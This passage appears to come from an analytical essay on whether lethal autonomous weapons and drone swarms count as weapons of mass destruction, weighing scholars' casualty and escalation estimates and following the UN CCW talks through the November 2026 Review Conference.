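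Mass killing depends on motive as well as ability. One of Choussat's readers suggested that terrorists who kill at random lose the power to bargain, since their enemies conclude that concessions would achieve nothing. Aguirre argued that selective weapons are more likely to be used than other weapons of mass destruction, because attackers who can single out the people they think deserve to die will have fewer qualms. Bogosian saw little historical support for this, and said that states go to war over their interests, however precise their weapons are. That may be true of states, but it does not answer Aguirre's worry about a movement that already wants to murder an ethnic group.

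### The threshold for a global catastrophe

An attack with autonomous weapons could kill as many people as some weapons of mass destruction and still fall far short of a global catastrophe. Maas and colleagues defined a global catastrophe as at least one million deaths across several regions, over a period of minutes to a few years. They concluded that swarms of autonomous weapons were unlikely to cause one in the near term, and they were considerably more worried about militaries using AI in nuclear weapons and the systems around them.

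Turchin asked what would have to be true for autonomous weapons to threaten humanity as a whole, and arrived at four conditions:

- Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, arrives late compared with narrower AI and with advances in manufacturing.
- Factories can make drones for less than a dollar each.
- Defences lag behind the weapons.
- The great powers come to treat drone swarms as a strategic weapon for attacking civilians.

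The condition about price comes from a calculation. Turchin rounded the world's population up to 10 billion and assumed that each drone could kill at most one person. At $30 each, the price of a small camera drone in 2018, one drone per person would cost $300 billion, even if every drone worked and delivery were free. He assumed that a superpower would spend at most $100 billion on such a weapon, and he wanted that budget to cover several drones per person. Chulyk's price for an autonomous drone is at least 2,000 times too high to meet this condition.

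Turchin concluded that drone swarms alone were unlikely to cause human extinction. He put the chance at about 1%, based on personal judgement and not a model. He thought it much more likely that they would contribute to the collapse of civilisation during a world war that also involved nuclear and biological weapons.

### Cheaper wars between states

Simmons-Edler and colleagues see a more immediate danger that depends on none of Scharre's four assumptions. They assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons will obey basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than conventional war does. Even then, a government that sends machines instead of soldiers loses fewer of its own people, so starting a war carries less political risk. Rival powers could get into more small clashes, any of which might escalate, and a strong country could attack a weak one with less opposition at home.

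Aguirre's essay estimates how many deaths autonomous weapons could cause by making nuclear war more likely. He cited estimates that a large nuclear war would kill between one and seven billion people in its first year, and that the chance of one over the next few decades was between 0.5% and 20%. If autonomous weapons raised that chance by a tenth of its present value, the expected number of additional deaths would be between 500,000 and roughly 150 million. Bogosian weighed this risk against the lives that might be saved if machines replaced soldiers. About 87,000 people a year were dying in conflicts involving states, and if automation prevented a quarter of those deaths, it would save some 650,000 lives over three decades.

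Bogosian thought a one-tenth increase in the risk of nuclear war was too pessimistic, partly because governments have less reason to escalate after a clash in which few people die. But he acknowledged that the risk of nuclear escalation mattered much more than some of the direct effects he had debated. His own middle estimates were a 10% chance of nuclear war and four billion deaths if it happened, which give 400 million expected deaths. A relative increase of less than 0.2% in that chance, from 10% to about 10.02%, would therefore cancel the 650,000 lives saved, and an equally small decrease would double the benefit. Neither he nor Aguirre had the evidence to detect a change of that size in either direction.

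## The mass destruction label and the UN talks

Killing on a large scale does not by itself make something a weapon of mass destruction, since rifles have killed millions of people and are not classed as one. The usual starting point is a definition that the UN's Commission for Conventional Armaments adopted in August 1948. It covers atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon "comparable in destructive effect". The commission wrote it to settle which weapons lay outside its remit. In *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, a study published by the US Air Force, Kallenborn (2020) quotes the same words but dates them to 1946, the year the General Assembly first called for the elimination of atomic weapons.

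The clause on future weapons could cover autonomous weapons, but the weapons already in the category differ so much that it is hard to say how destructive a new weapon must be to qualify. By Kallenborn's figures, chemical weapons killed about 90,000 people in all of the First World War, and the single bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed at least that many. An assassin used ricin, a toxin, to kill one man. Kallenborn points out that if a new weapon only has to match the weakest chemical or biological weapon, handguns would qualify.

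A casualty threshold would avoid this problem, but no number has general support. Aguirre used 1,000 casualties. An attack that killed 8,000 people would pass that threshold but fall far short of the million deaths in Russell's example. Kallenborn relies on a review by Seth Carus, who found 20 different definitions of "weapon of mass destruction" in the US government alone. Some list types of weapon, while others are based on effect. A definition based on effect alone would include very large conventional bombs and even the airliners used in the attacks of 11 September 2001.

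Russell knows about these disputes and thinks they hardly matter. In his view, anything that lets one person kill a million people with a single typed command is obviously a weapon of mass destruction. This test considers both the number of deaths and how few people are needed to cause them, so a million rifles do not pass it. It is stricter than the traditional list, since chemical weapons would probably fail. Most people would accept the label for a weapon that passed, but the dispute over the fourth premise is about whether a small antipersonnel autonomous weapon ever could.

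Kallenborn instead asked why people treat weapons of mass destruction as a separate category, and found three reasons: the harm they do, the moral objections to them, and the unusual ways in which they kill. He then applied these criteria to armed, fully autonomous drone swarms, whose drones move, choose targets and coordinate without a person. He concluded that the swarms qualify on harm, because a large enough swarm can exceed any threshold, and on morality, because they cannot adequately tell civilians from combatants. They do not qualify on method, because they kill with ordinary bullets and explosives. He added that any autonomous weapon capable of mass casualties could qualify, so his conclusion does not really depend on coordination.

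The argument from harm is weaker than it looks, because any weapon can exceed any threshold if there are enough of them. The absence of a ceiling matters only if large numbers are easy to achieve. Kallenborn's example of a swarm that would pass virtually any threshold has 10,000 drones carrying large bombs and missiles, which is closer to an air force than to Russell's shipping container. In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, he also cited the chipmaker Intel, which flew 100 drones together in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018, but flying in formation is a different task from finding people. He concedes that swarms are less lethal than traditional weapons of mass destruction, and that nuclear weapons will probably remain the more reliable deterrent because there are so many defences against drones.

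### Selective or indiscriminate

Kallenborn classes these weapons as weapons of mass destruction partly because they cannot choose their victims properly. Russell seems to have the opposite fear, that they can. He writes that a swarm could kill all the males between 12 and 60 in a city, or every member of an ethnic or religious group, and leave the buildings standing.

A weapon could be selective in Russell's sense and indiscriminate in the legal one. Its software might pick out men of a certain apparent age, with some errors, but be unable to distinguish the soldiers among them. Kallenborn gives the example of a farmer with a rifle, whom a weapon could mistake for a fighter even if it recognised the rifle perfectly. A wounded soldier is another hard case, because the law protects him but his uniform does not show it.

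But using an indiscriminate weapon and targeting an ethnic group are different wrongs. An indiscriminate weapon is unlawful because nobody can aim it only at combatants. When someone deliberately sends a weapon against an ethnic group, the crime lies in the choice of target, and people have committed that crime with machetes. Selectivity is a reason to fear what a murderous government or movement would do with autonomous weapons. If anything, though, it counts against calling them weapons of mass destruction, because a nuclear bomb or a cloud of gas kills whoever happens to be there.

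Improvements in the technology would also affect the two arguments differently. Kallenborn's study says that autonomous swarms will fail to discriminate "in the near term". It draws on a 2012 forecast by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who expected only limited discrimination, in narrow circumstances, within 50 years. It also gives the contrary view of the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who thinks robots may one day distinguish civilians better than soldiers do, partly because a machine doesn't need to shoot first to protect itself. The shorter article calls the inability "inherent", which is more than the study supports. If Arkin is right, the weapons will stop meeting Kallenborn's moral criterion as they get better at the kind of killing Russell describes, and the case for the label will then rest on harm alone.

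### Escalation without a threshold

Russell thinks the most important difference between autonomous and nuclear weapons is that autonomous weapons are scalable. A conflict could grow smoothly from ten casualties to a thousand and then to a hundred thousand, without anyone crossing an identifiable line. Governments could get used to each step, and outsiders might never feel they had to act.

Chemical weapons show how drawing a line against a type of weapon can increase support for military action. In 2012 President Obama called their use in Syria a "red line". A *Washington Post* poll that year, which Kallenborn cites, found that 17% of Americans favoured military involvement in Syria, but 63% would favour it if the Syrian government used chemical weapons against its people. The pollsters did not specify a number of victims. Obama did not intervene in the end, so the line did not guarantee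 military action, though Donald Trump ordered strikes in 2018 after further chemical attacks.

Autonomous weapons currently have no clear line that their use would cross. Kallenborn suggests that an attack on civilians by 10,000 drones might justify intervention and that an attack on a military base by two probably would not, and he doubts that anyone could fix an exact threshold in between. Gradual escalation is therefore a good reason to worry about these weapons but an awkward argument for calling them weapons of mass destruction, because a clear line is one of the features that make that category useful. A complete ban would create a line, since the first use of any such weapon would be a violation, but this argument for a treaty does not depend on the mass destruction label.

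### What the label would change

The label would have little direct legal effect. Kallenborn notes that the Outer Space Treaty and the Seabed Treaty both restrict weapons of mass destruction without defining them, so they would apply to autonomous swarms if governments accepted the label. But these treaties restrict placing weapons in space and on the ocean floor, which an attacker would not need to do to kill people in a city. No treaty bans weapons of mass destruction as a class. Biological and chemical weapons each have their own convention, and several states openly keep nuclear weapons.

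Kallenborn expects more from the political effects. He wants the United States to declare these swarms weapons of mass destruction, extend export controls to them, and consider making the agencies that deal with nuclear, chemical and biological threats responsible for them too. He admits that inspectors would struggle to verify a ban, because full autonomy exists mainly in code.

Some scholars would rather drop the term "weapons of mass destruction". They object that it groups together weapons that work differently, vary greatly in destructiveness and need different countermeasures, and that politicians can exploit it to win support for a war. Adding autonomous weapons would make the category even less coherent. Vaccines, gas masks and radiation detectors are useless against a drone, so an agency with expertise in all three would have to develop new expertise to counter one.

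Kallenborn replies that alternatives such as "CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) lump the same weapons together. To answer the worry about politicians, he cites the Syria poll, in which support for intervention jumped at the words "chemical weapons", and argues that the public does not need the broader term to react strongly. This is a fair answer, but it undermines part of his own case. If people respond to a particular weapon and its history, calling drones weapons of mass destruction may not make people react to them as they do to poison gas.

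### Russell's reception in Geneva

The label was also an awkward fit for the CCW, which deals with conventional weapons. After his 2015 address, Russell found himself "extremely popular" with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, and unpopular with the Americans and the British. He suspects that the two Western delegations wanted to keep their military superiority over any enemy that might develop AI weapons. His argument that powerful states had the most to lose persuaded those states least. The enthusiasm of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela is also surprising, since cheap weapons are supposed to favour weaker states, but they may have expected the weapons to be used against them.

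At the premiere of *Slaughterbots* in 2017, the Russian ambassador angrily asked why the meeting was discussing science fiction, and said such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Earlier that year, a Turkish manufacturer had unveiled the Kargu. It is much larger than the drone in the film, but it made the ambassador's estimate look doubtful.

Russell still hopes that the United States and Britain will recognise the argument as one they have already accepted for biological weapons. Nixon renounced those weapons in 1969, and Britain helped to start the negotiations that led to the Biological Weapons Convention. The precedent shows that a great power can renounce a weapon out of self-interest. But the United States gave up little, because it had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies and its generals doubted how useful biological weapons would be in battle. The war in Ukraine has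 shown that drones are useful in battle, so the precedent applies better to weapons useful mainly for massacring civilians than to autonomous weapons in general. The treaty also failed to stop the Soviet Union, which joined it and secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme.

### A minimum size

In late 2019, Tegmark invited advocates and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house in Boston to look for a compromise. The group included AI researchers and people with military, diplomatic and arms control experience. After a discussion that seemed to be making no progress, they considered a limited ban that would rule out small antipersonnel weapons by setting a minimum weight and explosive payload for autonomous weapons.

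The model for the proposal was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. Russia had a new musket ball that burst inside the victim, and its diplomats considered the weapon inhumane and feared an arms race. They convened a meeting that banned exploding projectiles under 400 grams, and Russell says the ban still roughly holds. A modern version would let the major powers keep developing autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft, so none would have to fear a surprise from a rival.

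This proposal follows most directly from the scale argument, which does not concern submarines or tanks. Russell nevertheless thought it only "better than nothing", because it would in practice concede that machines may decide whom to kill. Manufacturers competing to make cheaper and more agile weapons would keep pushing against the limit, and a black market would probably appear. He thinks the bans on chemical and biological weapons have worked partly because they are morally simple. They even forbid armies to use irritants that police may use at home.

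Russell's worry that the limit will erode is practical and seems justified. His objection to the concession to machines is moral, of the kind he had decided would not move governments in 2015. He evidently wants a ban for reasons besides scale, but a government that accepted only the scale argument could reasonably stop at the size limit.

### Scale in the UN texts

The Group of Governmental Experts has produced two main texts, and scale is a minor topic in both. The eleven guiding principles of 2019 mostly concern the law of war, human responsibility for the use of force, and accountability through a chain of command. One principle, which bears on Russell's concerns, is that states developing or acquiring these weapons should consider the risk of proliferation and the risk that terrorist groups will get hold of them. It leaves each state to weigh those risks for itself, and none of the principles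 covers how many weapons one person could launch.

The group adopted its second text, a set of elements for a possible agreement, on 4 September 2026. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the talks, summarised it a week later at a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He listed a description of the weapons, the application of the law of war, a requirement for control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk, and rules on responsibility. He did not mention numbers, proliferation or terrorists.

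The group's earlier draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), went further. It included a clause under which states would refrain from making, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. In den Bosch cut what appears to be a later version of this clause the day before the group adopted its report. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of that day's session, some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and he thought "should" might weaken states' existing obligations. Brazil regretted the cut, and Austria regretted losing the passage on manufacturing. Armenia would have liked the text to cover transfers and the risk of weapons ending up in the wrong hands.

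Even the original clause would have done little about the weapons Russell describes, because it applied only to weapons that cannot comply with the law. A small antipersonnel weapon that recognised soldiers accurately could comply, so a factory could have kept making it by the million. The draft still gave no legal basis for banning weapons that can comply with the law, which Greece had asked about in 2015.

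The description of the weapons, however, fits Russell's argument quite well. According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch said in the closing hours that what counts is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. The description covers a weapon that chooses its own victims from a category, so it would cover one sent to kill all the men in a city.

The requirement of human control doesn't mention scale, but it could also limit it if governments take it to mean that a person has to judge each strike. Türkiye, where the Kargu comes from, stated for the record that the requirement creates no new legal standard and does not demand constant direct control. It also holds that weapons may perform autonomous functions within limits a person has authorised beforehand. A permissive version of that reading might let one person's authorisation cover 10,000 weapons.

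The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed a rule that would come closer to stopping the weapons in Russell's argument. In a working paper for the September session, it recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that are designed or used to target people directly (ICRC, 2026). The rule would have no size limit for manufacturers to gradually weaken, and it would still allow autonomous weapons against some military objects.

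Russell predicted in 2022 that the diplomacy would move to the UN General Assembly, where one country cannot block a decision. Part of it has since done so, and in December 2023 the Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. In the preamble, the Assembly expressed concern about an arms race and about proliferation, including to non-state actors. This wording is closer to the 2015 open letter than anything in In den Bosch's summary, but the resolution is not binding.

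### The November 2026 mandate

The September report left the next step to the CCW's Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report understated the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Austria agreed, and warned that another mandate only to discuss the subject would solve nothing.

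Austria, Belgium and Ireland joined Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in proposing a new protocol. They wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft by the end of that year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Other European governments were more cautious. Britain wanted a new mandate that could "command broad support" and did not ask for a treaty. France had stressed in September that the elements were not a treaty. Peru's ambassador, who chaired the committee that handled the subject, called the September report an important milestone.

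Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Its delegate said that existing law applies in full, that autonomous weapons offer big advantages in complying with it, and that each state should decide what form human control takes. The United States was among the countries that opposed a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to Ziegler. None of these positions depended on the argument that a few people could use autonomous weapons to kill a million.

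Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Løvold counts 130 countries that have signalled support for a treaty, including support expressed outside the conference. In 2022, Russell counted 30 in favour of a ban. These figures measure slightly different things, but support has clearly grown.

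The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. Experts have two years to draft a text, but governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weakness of the agreement to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel. Ziegler records that Stop Killer Robots called the result the lowest common denominator, while the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had presided, called it a significant step forward. Supporters of a treaty got a drafting process and a deadline, though the deadline is a year later than the seven states had asked for.

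Because the CCW works by consensus, the United States or Russia can still block any text the experts write. Russell's alternative is a treaty negotiated outside the UN, like the 1997 ban on antipersonnel landmines. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban. A similar treaty might stigmatize autonomous weapons, but some of the countries best able to mass-produce them would still be free to do so.
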